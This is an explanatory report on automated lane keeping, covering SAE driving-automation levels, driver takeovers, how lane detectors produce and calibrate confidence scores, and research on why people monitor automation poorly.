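# Taking back control when an automated car is unsure of its lane, and whether showing its confidence helps

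## What must the driver do when the car steers itself?

Driving automation is the hardware and software that steers a car, controls its speed, or does both for long stretches of a journey. To steer on a motorway, the system has to find the lane. A camera detects the painted lines, software works out where the car is between them, and the system steers to keep it there. But paint wears off, and rain, low sun and roadworks can hide what remains. When the system loses the lane, a person has to steer. How well they take over depends on what they were doing, what warning they got and how much time is left. One proposed remedy is a *confidence display*, which is any signal that shows the driver how sure the automation is. Whether this helps depends on what the driver was already supposed to be doing, which varies with the kind of automation.

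The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's standard J3016, which sorts it into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination. Each level is defined by which parts of the task the automation performs and who takes over when it cannot continue.

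Lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane, counts as Level 1 when it works alone. Combined with automatic speed control, it counts as Level 2, or partial automation. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all the driving, including watching the road, but only under set conditions such as a certain kind of road, a top speed or good weather. The standard leaves out lane keeping assistance that only nudges a drifting car back, because a momentary nudge does not change the driver's role.

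### One worn line, two duties

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, towards a stretch where traffic has worn away most of the left-hand lane line.

When a Level 2 system is steering, the driver must watch the road, notice when the lane line is worn, and steer as soon as the car begins to drift, whether or not a chime sounds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' summary of the levels, describes this as being ready to take control "with or without warning". The table of roles in J3016, which appears in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, likewise has the Level 2 driver take over the entire driving task immediately whenever necessary. The standard gives a similar example at Level 1, in which a camera fault stops a steering feature from reliably detecting lane markings. The feature switches off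 at the same moment as it puts a malfunction message on the centre console, so the driver must take over steering without advance warning, and a Level 2 driver is no better protected.

When a Level 3 system is steering, the driver may be watching a video, so the system is responsible for detecting the worn line. It must issue a *takeover request*, the signal that the driver must take over now (J3016 calls it a request to intervene), and keep driving in the meantime. SAE International specifies only that this period lasts "at least several seconds". Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, gave the driver at most ten seconds to respond before it began an emergency stop, according to Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022). At 90 km/h, a car travels 250 metres in ten seconds. If the system has lost the lane, it must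 keep steering over that distance even though its camera can no longer find the lane's edges. Makers therefore add other means of locating the car. BMW's Level 3 system, for instance, combined its cameras with radar, lidar (a laser scanner), precise maps and positioning, as Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* describes.

Under J3016, some Level 3 systems can bring the car to a safe stop by themselves in some circumstances, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but Level 3 doesn't require this ability. Systems at Level 4 and above must always have it. At Level 3, the person is still the fallback. The standard calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who becomes the driver again on taking over. This report uses "driver" for both.

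Drivers may not carry out these duties. A J3016 level describes the role that the design expects of a person, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. Greater capability alone does not remove the driver's duty. BMW's Highway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but it is still Level 2, so they must keep their eyes on the road. The upgrade that Tesla announced in China in December 2026 steers through city junctions and responds to pedestrians, but the driver must still supervise it, as The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* notes. A level also applies to the feature in use, not to the car. One car may offer Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 2 once the jam clears, and the driver's duty changes with it.

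### From the signal to steady driving

In a takeover, the driver resumes control of steering and speed from the automation. At Level 3, this involves several overlapping steps. The driver in the example is watching a video, which is a *non-driving task*, meaning any activity unrelated to driving. The car issues a takeover request using sound, light, vibration or some combination of these. The driver looks up from the screen to the road and takes hold of the wheel. The driver then has to decide what to do, do it, and settle back into ordinary driving.

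To decide well, a driver needs *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is going on around the car. A driver can lack it even with both hands on the wheel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes the three levels into which psychologists usually divide it: perceiving the things in the scene, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what they will do next. On the worn stretch, that means seeing that the left-hand line has gone and that a lorry is alongside, understanding that the steering has nothing to follow on that side, and anticipating a drift towards the lorry.

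For that reason, it matters when researchers stop timing a takeover. *Takeover time* is the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, which some studies define as the first visible sign of readiness, such as a hand returning to the wheel, and others as the first deliberate input. Studies generally detect deliberate input when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal travels more than a tenth of its range. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), uses deliberate input because the time people take to get their hands and feet into place barely changes from one situation to another, probably because much of it is reflex. Even deliberate input is weak evidence that the driver has understood the scene. Gruden and his co-authors report that in an earlier study of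 theirs, some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid the collision.

The driver's takeover time must fit within the *time budget*, the time between the takeover request and the moment when the car reaches the hazard or the system reaches its limit. (Some papers call it lead time.) A very long budget can also cause problems, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe the relation between budget and takeover quality as an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows past the time the driver needs, then get worse once it is too long. Their curve is a qualitative pattern that isn't fitted to data, so it can't be used to find the best number of seconds. No single number would suit everyone anyway, because takeover times differ widely between people and situations.

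A takeover continues after the driver touches the controls, through a period of *stabilisation* in which weaving and speed changes die down to the driver's normal level. Gruden and colleagues pooled two driving-simulator experiments, both on a city road with four takeovers per scenario, and found that weaving and speed settled in eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. They also review studies that found longer recoveries. In three experiments where drivers had to say "stable" once they felt in full control, the average times ranged from 11.5 to 28.7 seconds. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after the takeover. The measures differ too much to average, but a prompt takeover can still be followed by poor lane keeping.

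Little of this applies directly to Level 2. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, which removes a step from taking over, but may get no takeover request. Without one, researchers have to measure takeover time from some other event, such as when the steering fails or the car begins to drift.

### Limits the system detects and failures it misses

Unlike in the cases so far, the system may not detect that it has a problem. For example, the software may mistake a tar seam beside the worn line for the lane edge. The car then follows the seam smoothly towards the next lane, with no chime. This is a *silent failure*, meaning one that the automation does not detect or announce.

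| On the worn stretch | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The system still finds the lane, but only just | The driver watches the road and stays ready to steer | The driver may go on with the video |
| The system detects that it has lost the lane | The driver steers at once; any message may come only as the steering stops | The system issues a takeover request and drives on for several seconds; the driver takes over within the time budget |
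| The system follows the wrong line and does not detect it | The driver must notice and correct the course unprompted | No request comes; the driver has to act only if the failure is evident |

The bottom right-hand cell is the troubling one. J3016 requires the Level 3 driver to be receptive to takeover requests and to "evident" system failures. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, repeats this wording. A driver watching a film would notice a burst tyre, but probably not a slow drift along a tar seam, at least until the car had gone some way. At Level 2 the standard does make the driver responsible for silent failures, but that works only if the driver is watching, and people monitor reliable machines poorly.

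"Failure" here has a broader meaning than in J3016. The standard uses "system failure" only for malfunctions that stop the automation from doing its part reliably, and excludes brief lapses caused by the design limits of Level 1 and Level 2 systems. By that definition, a lane-centring system that loses a worn line for two seconds has not failed. Such lapses count as failures here because the car may still leave its lane.

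### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few people can buy a Level 3 car. Mercedes-Benz opened German orders for Drive Pilot in May 2022, at first for heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. The American version worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The company left the system out of the 2026 facelifts of the S-Class and the EQS, the two models that had offered it. It plans a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has named no date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW sold its Personal Pilot L3 in Germany from 2024 to mid-2026, with a 60 km/h limit and a price of about €6,000, then dropped it from the facelifted 7 Series. The company's development chief conceded in BMWBlog's *BMW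 Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) that too few customers wanted it. Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025.

China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 saloons, a Changan limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing and a BAIC Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes them as approved for sale. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) calls the approvals conditional and says a second batch of pilot approvals is under way, which suggests a more limited release than an ordinary launch. Volkswagen obtained a permit in October 2026 and BYD in December, but only for testing. BYD's covers speeds up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's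 *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). In the United States, General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

Carmakers have meanwhile focused on more capable Level 2 systems. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes this to cost, weak demand and liability, which passes to the manufacturer at Level 3. Most people whose car steers itself therefore have the Level 2 duty to watch the road throughout and step in without being asked. Experiments on Level 3 takeovers still help explain how drivers regain control, but their participants were usually allowed to look away from the road, which Level 2 drivers are not.

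### What a confidence display might change

A confidence display would matter mainly in the case in the table's top row, where the system can still find the lane, but only just. A bar might shrink or a light might turn amber while the steering still works, whereas without a display there may be no change inside the car. Two claims about how this affects drivers need testing, and both could be true of the same driver on the same journey.

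One claim is that the display prepares drivers to take over. At Level 2, a falling reading would draw the driver's attention to the road where the steering may fail. At Level 3, it would let a driver who is watching a video look up and notice the lorry before any takeover request, so they would have less left to do once the time budget starts. If so, drivers with a display should take over sooner or more steadily when the lane markings fade.

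The other claim is that the display gives drivers a reason to look away. After an hour of high readings, a Level 2 driver may start checking the gauge instead of the road, although the duty to watch the road has not changed. That would do little harm if the reading fell whenever the system went wrong, but it might stay high on the tar seam. If this claim is right, drivers with a display are likely to watch the road less while the reading is high and to be slower to catch failures that don't lower it.

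## How does a car find its lane, and does it know when it is unsure?

A confidence display has to show a number that falls when the steering is about to go wrong. On the worn stretch of motorway, the number should fall as the left-hand line fades. It should also fall when the software mistakes the tar seam for the line, but this is much harder to achieve. The difficulty comes from how the software turns a camera image into a steering angle, and from which step produces the number.

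### From image to lines

A camera behind the windscreen takes around twenty images a second. Older software searched each image for lane lines using rules engineers wrote by hand. It picked out sharp changes in brightness, warped the image into a view from above, and fitted lines through the bright strips that remained. Newer software uses a neural network, a program that engineers train on road images with the lane lines already marked.

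A frame is flat, so the software must also work out how far away each piece of paint is. *LaneCPP* (Pittner, Janai and Condurache, 2024) splits this task into finding the road surface and locating the markings on it. If the software treats a rising road as level, it puts the lines in the wrong place even when it has picked out the right pixels. Distance makes this worse, because a pixel covers far more road at 80 metres than at 10. The paper's detector has built-in assumptions about the physical shape of roads and lanes, partly to avoid unpredictable output.

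The output of this step is easiest to see in openpilot, because its design is public. openpilot is open-source Level 2 software that the company comma makes and owners add to a car they already have. In October 2026, comma's home page, *make driving chill*, put the number of cars using its devices at more than 30,000. In September 2026, the US road safety regulator was investigating five crashes linked to comma's products, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. In some of them, the car reportedly hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane, which is a different problem from losing the lane.

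*WIP* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of openpilot. Its network produced 192 points for each lane line, each with a position and a standard deviation, which measures how far off that position might be. Suppose the network places a point 1.80 metres to the left of the car, with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve and the standard deviation is accurate, the real line is between 1.60 and 2.00 metres away about 95 times in 100.

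The network also gave each line a single *confidence score* between 0 and 1. To train this output, comma used binary cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. For a score of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05 if the line exists and 3.0 if it doesn't. Training therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but only the kinds that occur in the training images.

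A score trained this way indicates whether a line is there, while the standard deviations indicate how accurately the network has placed it. A crisp line 80 metres ahead may therefore have a high score but large standard deviations. If a line close to the car is fading, its score may be low even though the remaining flecks of paint are enough to locate it accurately. When the car wrongly follows the tar seam, the score may still be high and the standard deviations small.

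### Missing lines and misleading ones

The line may not show up in the camera image if traffic has worn the paint away, snow covers it, a lorry blocks the view, or low sun overwhelms the camera. The image then contains little that looks like a line, so a well-trained detector should give a low score.

Other conditions add something that looks like a line. Huang and Teller (2010), in *Probabilistic Lane Estimation using Basis Curves*, mention tree shadows and lens flare as sources of false detections. Tar seams, stop lines and kerbs can have the same effect. Roadworks are the hardest case because crews lay temporary lines but often leave the old ones visible, so the frame contains two sets of real markings. A detector that picks the old set may place those lines to within a few centimetres, but neither the score nor the spread measures whether they still apply.

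Researchers also distinguish between two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the image, such as glare or spray, and more training cannot remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, for example when a road layout is unlike any in its training images. An ordinary confidence score responds fairly well to noise but poorly to unfamiliar scenes, because the network has to score those scenes using patterns it learned from different ones.

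Losing one lane line can be worse than losing both. A patent application on uspto.report describes cars with lane centring that unexpectedly move or jump sideways when road conditions change, and gives a missing right-hand marker as an example. This might happen at an exit, where the right-hand line bends away with the slip road. Suppose a car steers for the midpoint between the lines of a 3.5-metre lane. If its detector follows the right-hand line until it is two metres further out, the midpoint shifts one metre to the right and the car follows.

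### Following the line between frames

Lines do not move much in a twentieth of a second, so software can use earlier frames to steady its estimate. A common tool is the Kalman filter. For each new frame, it first predicts where the line should now be, given the last estimate and the car's own movement. It then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

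The weight K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the new measurement, where variance is the standard deviation squared. Suppose the filter predicts that the line is 1.80 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, and a blurred new frame puts it at 2.00 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres. K is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, so the filter moves its estimate by a fifth of the 20-centimetre difference, or 4 centimetres, to 1.84 metres.

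If a frame shows no line, the filter keeps its prediction and widens the spread. This gets the car across the gaps in a dashed line. At 25 metres a second, a car passes a twelve-metre gap in about half a second. When the lines are missing for longer, makers need a rule for when to stop relying on the prediction. One patent application on uspto.report describes a car that loses one lane marker and drives on for a set time using the other, while calculating a separate probability for its intended path.

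For the same purpose, the older openpilot used a recurrent network that combined each new frame with an internal memory of earlier frames.

Tracking can make a car more confident in a mistake the longer the mistake continues, which matters for any display of that confidence. A simple Kalman filter treats each measurement as independent evidence, but a tar seam mistaken for a lane marking looks the same in every frame. Ten independent measurements with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres would together give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.06 metres. The filter calculates the same 0.06 metres from ten views of one tar seam, although all ten share a single error.

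### From lines to steering

A lane-centring system then has to choose a path. The older openpilot had two candidates. One was the centre of the lane, halfway between the detected lines. The other was a predicted path, the network's direct estimate of where the car should go. As Liang, Jiao and colleagues describe it, the planning software added the lines and the predicted path together and used the confidence scores as weights. With a single weight w, for simplicity, the rule is:

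steering path = w × lane centre + (1 − w) × predicted path

Suppose the predicted path lies 0.30 metres left of the lane centre at some distance ahead. With clear lines and a weight of 0.9, the car aims 0.03 metres left of centre. If the paint fades and the weight drops to 0.2, it aims 0.24 metres left. A controller then calculates the steering angle needed to follow the resulting path, within limits on how fast the wheel can turn.

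In this design, a low lane score changed what the car steered by, but the car could keep steering. On the worn stretch, a driver watching a display of the score would have seen it drop sharply while the car perhaps drove on steadily along its predicted path.

comma has since dropped the lines from steering altogether. It began releasing models that did not refer to lane lines in 2021, according to its post *openpilot 0.11* (2026), at first as an option. The change became general in 2022 with version 0.8.15. comma's release notes, reproduced on the page *github commaai/openpilot v0.8.15*, confirm that path planning from then on used the network's end-to-end output instead of lane lines "at all times". "End-to-end" here means that a network goes from video to a driving path without detecting lines as a separate step.

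Later versions removed more of the hand-written code. Until 2025, comma used an optimiser to work out a feasible route from the car's actual position to the path a human would have driven. For steering, comma had already moved this step from the car to the training process. In *openpilot 0.10*, comma reports removing the optimiser entirely for steering. The network now learns to plan from wherever the car is and to converge on the centre of the lane.

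Version 0.11 has two networks. One still predicts lane lines and road edges, but comma uses these only to draw the picture on the screen. The other is a small transformer, a type of network suited to sequences. It takes in the last two seconds of driving at five frames a second and chooses the car's actions. To train it, comma runs it inside a learned simulator, a much larger network that generates driving video, and adds disturbances to the steering so that the smaller network learns to recover.

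So the lines on an openpilot screen are no longer what the car steers by. If a display took its reading from their scores, it could fall on a stretch that the car handles well, or stay high while the steering network goes wrong. (openpilot has an on-screen confidence signal as well, which belongs with the other displays that cars now carry.)

*SUPER-AD* (2025) criticises end-to-end planners more broadly for treating what the car perceives as fully reliable, which leaves the planner unable to recognise or compensate for an ambiguous scene. The older openpilot passed its uncertainty about the lane lines to the planner. In version 0.11 the lines do not reach the planner at all, so any caution about a faded lane has to come from what the steering network learned in training. That may work well on the road, but it doesn't produce a confidence figure that a dashboard could display.

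### When 0.95 means 95 in 100

Wherever the number comes from, a driver can only use it if it means what it appears to mean. Engineers call scores *calibrated* when they match observed accuracy. *How To Make Your Cell Tracker Say "I dunno!"* (2025), a paper about following living cells through microscope images, gives the usual definition, which applies equally to lanes. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s,

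P(the output is right, given score s) = s

Researchers usually measure how far off a system's confidence scores are with the *expected calibration error*, the average difference between the score and the actual chance of being right. Exact scores seldom repeat, so researchers group outputs with similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that were right.

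If a detector processes 1,000 frames, we can count it as right in each frame where it places the lane's lines within ten centimetres of their true position.

| Score | Frames | Right | Share right | Gap | Share of frames × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.07. In every row, the score is higher than the share of right answers, so the detector is overconfident. This result depends on the ten-centimetre tolerance. With a tolerance of thirty centimetres, more frames would count as right, and the same scores might be too low.

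Engineers can correct scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds, divides by one fixed number and converts back. It works badly here. Dividing by 1.34 turns 0.95 into the correct 0.90, but it lowers 0.70 only to 0.65 instead of 0.60, and it raises 0.40 to 0.42 when it should fall to 0.30. A more flexible method such as isotonic regression can learn any rule that keeps the scores in order, though it may make some equal. It would map the three scores to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, which would leave no calibration error on these frames.

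### Confident mistakes inside a good average

The top row of the table contains 60 frames in which the detector scored 0.95 and was wrong. Suppose 40 of these came from one stretch of roadworks, where the detector followed the old lines and was wrong in every frame. At twenty frames a second, that is two seconds, or 50 metres at motorway speed. The detector was right in 540 of the other 560 frames in the row, or 96%, so on ordinary road its score of 0.95 closely matched how often it was right.

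The expected calibration error is still 0.07, because it depends only on the totals in each row. Recalibration lowers the score in the roadworks from 0.95 to 0.90 and removes the measured error, but the car still follows the wrong lines with that score. To find the problem, someone has to check roadworks, snow and night driving separately, using labelled examples of each.

Averages can also hide errors in individual bins. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) shows this in a related task, predicting whether a vehicle will change lanes. It compares raw probabilities with the results of three correction methods: isotonic regression, beta calibration and Venn-ABERS, which gives a range instead of a single probability. The corrections helped, but for one of the two models, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes was large in some probability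 ranges even though the average error was fairly small.

Some researchers therefore also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.10 in the table). It would expose a bad bin but miss the roadworks, because those 40 frames share a bin with 560 good ones.

A display needs scores that are low before failures and high elsewhere, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee this. The detector in the example was right on 750 frames out of 1,000, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every frame a score of 0.75. But the driver couldn't tell from a constant score when the detector was likely to fail.

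### What recent work adds to the score

Research from 2025 and 2026 has addressed several of these weaknesses, mostly to improve or test detectors, and only indirectly to help drivers.

*GFSR* (2026) deals with the difference between finding a line and placing it. A lane detector typically proposes many overlapping candidates for each line, discards those below a threshold, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate among those that overlap. Because the score mainly reflects whether a line exists, the detector may keep a poorly placed candidate. The authors argue that the ideal score is a product:

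W = Y × q

Y is 1 if there is a lane line and 0 if not, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the candidate overlaps the true line. The detector has an extra output trained to estimate q, and it multiplies this estimate by the existence score. If one candidate has an existence score of 0.95 and an estimated q of 0.5, and another has 0.80 and 0.9, the usual ranking by existence score keeps the first. The new ranking keeps the second, because its product is 0.72 and the first candidate's is 0.475.

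This is closer to what a driver needs, since a badly placed line can make the car steer badly. But it wouldn't solve the roadworks case unless the training images included old lines marked as wrong. Without them, the product is high because the old line exists and the candidate fits it well.

A second line of work tests whether a system's stated uncertainty identifies its own errors. *Invascal* (2026) does this on SemanticKITTI, a public dataset of laser scans in which a network labels each point as road, car, building and so on. It measures calibration twice, once for the label probabilities and once for the uncertainty as a signal of failure. Two of the training methods it compares rank about the same on both measures, but their uncertainty is less well calibrated than their probabilities. This finding comes from laser scans and may not carry over to lane cameras, but it suggests that a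 maker who has checked a detector's probabilities should not assume that a separate uncertainty reading is equally reliable.

*LanePerf* (2025) examines how to estimate a lane detector's F1 score on unfamiliar roads, where nobody has marked the true lines. The F1 score combines the share of detected lines that are real with the share of real lines that the detector finds. The paper adapts five existing methods for comparison, the simplest of which uses average confidence as the estimate. In the table above, average confidence is 0.82 and true performance is 0.75 (using the share of right frames in place of F1), so this estimate would be 0.07 too high.

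Another method measures that gap on familiar roads and corrects for it on new ones. If average confidence fell to 0.70 on snowy roads, it would predict a performance of 0.63. This works only if the detector is as overconfident in snow as it was in the dry, and nobody knows whether it is. A third method compares the network's internal features on familiar and unfamiliar roads, so it can detect that the scenes differ even if the scores stay high. All of these methods describe performance over a whole set of images. A maker could use them to learn that a detector does poorly in snow, but they are too coarse to warn a driver about the next bend.

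Researchers already run into this problem when they move a detector between public datasets. *Towards Driving Oriented Metric* (2022) tested detectors on footage from comma after they had been trained on TuSimple, a widely used set of road images. To check whether the change of dataset mattered, the researchers trained four models further on 100 scenarios of comma footage, and the paper's conclusions held. This is only partly reassuring, because the lane lines in the extra training data came from openpilot's own detector, so the models partly learned to reproduce another detector's output.

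### The current frame and the next five seconds

The confidence score describes the lane line in the current frame, but a driver who sees 0.95 on a display may take it to mean that the car is 95% likely to stay in its lane. The driver wants to know about the next several seconds. At 25 metres a second, a car travels 125 metres in five seconds, and part of that distance is beyond the range at which the camera can place the lines accurately.

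Per-frame accuracy alone doesn't determine the chance that every frame in a five-second stretch is right. Five seconds contain 100 frames. If each frame had a 95% chance of being right and errors were independent, the chance of getting all 100 right would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If the frames were always all right or all wrong together, the chance would be 95%. Real errors come in clusters, so the actual chance is somewhere between the two.

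In any case, neither figure would be the chance that the car stays in its lane. A detection error in one frame hardly moves the car. A car may also detect every line correctly and still run wide because the bend is too tight for its steering, or the road ahead narrows for roadworks not yet in view.

A better approach is to predict directly whether the car will stay in its lane. Engineers could record many drives, note at each moment whether the car stayed in its lane for the next five seconds, and train a model to estimate that probability. They could then check the model's calibration against what happened. But if a driver takes the wheel after two seconds, nobody finds out whether the car would have stayed in its lane. Counting every intervention as a failure makes the model's estimates too low wherever drivers are nervous, and leaving interventions out removes many of the most dangerous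 cases.

Some companies have moved from rating lines to rating paths. NVIDIA, which sells computers and software to carmakers, describes combining several path predictions and using the result to judge when automated driving is safe and when the driver should take over. Disagreement among different methods is a useful sign of trouble and may catch mistakes that a single detector makes with high confidence. It helps less when the methods share a weakness, since they will agree on the wrong path if they all follow the old lines through the roadworks. NVIDIA set out to test its system by driving a 50-mile motorway loop in Silicon Valley without any intervention. Completing it would be evidence of good driving, but a drive without failures can't show whether confidence would have dropped before one.

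### A steady reading or a quick one

Raw scores jump about. A patch of shadow or a gap in the paint may push the score down for a few frames, and a light that flickered with each dip would be distracting and soon ignored. Designers can smooth the reading by blending each new score with the previous reading:

new reading = a × new score + (1 − a) × previous reading

A small value of a gives a steady display, but it also delays bad news. Suppose the score has been 0.95 for some time, drops to 0.30 and stays there, and the display turns amber when its reading falls below 0.50. At twenty frames a second and 25 metres a second, the choice of a has these effects:

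| Weight on the newest score (a) | Lowest reading if the score drops for only half a second | Time until amber if the drop lasts | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 (amber) | 0.1 seconds | 2.5 metres |
| 0.1 | 0.53 (no change) | 0.6 seconds | 15 metres |
| 0.02 | 0.83 (no change) | about 3 seconds | 74 metres |

The middle setting doesn't respond to the half-second dip, but it delays the driver's warning by about half a second. The slowest setting barely responds to the dip, but it takes three seconds to change colour, which is a large part of any takeover. These delays add to any delay from the lane tracker's own smoothing.

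Designers can make the display drop quickly and recover slowly, or turn amber below 0.50 and green again only above 0.70, so that a score hovering around the threshold doesn't make it flash. The driver then sees amber sooner and for longer, including many times when the line comes back by itself. Smoothing makes no difference on the tar seam, where the raw score never falls.

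## Why do people monitor automation badly?

When a car follows a tar seam and its confidence score stays high, only the driver can catch the mistake. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and psychologists had worked out many of the reasons before carmakers sold lane centring. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which may be harder than the old job.

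### The work left over

Lane centring fits this description. The software steers where the lane markings are clear and steering is easy. The driver has to take over where the line is worn, where roadworks have left two sets of markings, or where the road is wet and the sun is low. These tasks fall to the driver because the software handles only the easy ones, not because they suit a person who hasn't steered for twenty minutes.

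Bainbridge divides the operator's remaining work into taking over and monitoring. Taking over requires knowing how far to move a control and when, and this knowledge fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth. An expert who has only watched for months may therefore control the process like a beginner. They may also struggle to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or their own last correction was poor.

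A driver who grabs the wheel as the car drifts can have the same trouble, turning too far and then weaving. But most drivers still steer by hand every day in town, so they are less likely to lose the skill than someone who only watches dials. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience. The equivalent on the road would be a driver who has used lane centring since passing the test and has rarely steered on a motorway without it.

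The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information. Researchers call such a person *out of the loop*, meaning that they have lost track of the state of the process because they stopped acting on it. A driver in this position lacks the situation awareness needed to take over well.

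Automation can also hide a developing problem by correcting for it, which Bainbridge calls camouflage. Suppose a crosswind pushes the car to the right and the lane-centring system holds the wheel slightly to the left to compensate. A driver with their hands in their lap doesn't feel this correction. If the system then loses the lane and stops steering, the car starts moving right. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a car that smoothly follows a tar seam instead of a lane marking gives the driver no obvious sign that the system has failed.

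She argues that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, even an operator who fully understands the situation can't help, so the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process at all. In a Level 2 car, anyone looking through the windscreen can often see worn lane paint some seconds before the car reaches it. Without that warning, Level 2 driving would be hard to defend by her standard, so the case for it depends heavily on whether drivers look.

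### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge doubted that people would monitor automation well. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face and report its rare double steps. People missed more double steps as the session went on. From this *vigilance decline*, she concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

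People in such experiments get worse but still catch many of the signals, so "can't" is too strong. Although a motorway is much busier than a blank clock face, most of what happens on it has nothing to do with whether the car is steering correctly, and the event a Level 2 driver must catch may not occur for hundreds of kilometres.

Plant managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings in a log. Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Cars that require an occasional tug on the steering wheel have a similar weakness, because a driver can tug the wheel without looking at the road. Bainbridge thought that alarms would have to do the basic monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

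### An experiment with four gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people in total, on how people monitor automation that sometimes fails. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which tested 24 adults.

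Each participant had three tasks in a simple flight simulation on a computer. They did two manually, keeping a drifting target in the middle of a window with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks. Automation handled the third, watching four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. Usually the automation lit a red lamp and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

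For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but should focus on the two manual jobs.

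In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. (According to the 1993 paper, the gap began about 20 minutes in.) Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but still didn't catch up.

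In this experiment, people monitored the automation worse when its reliability never changed. Participants whose automation always caught 87.5% of faults did about as badly as those whose automation always caught 56.25%, so the experiment doesn't show that very reliable automation makes people complacent. The group whose automation varied in reliability didn't have more failures to practise on, since the constant and variable groups both had to catch an average of 4.5 faults per block. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter strengthens this view.

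When the gauges were the only task, people were very efficient at catching the faults that the automation missed, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Boredom alone can't explain the poor monitoring, because participants neglected the gauges when they had other work to do.

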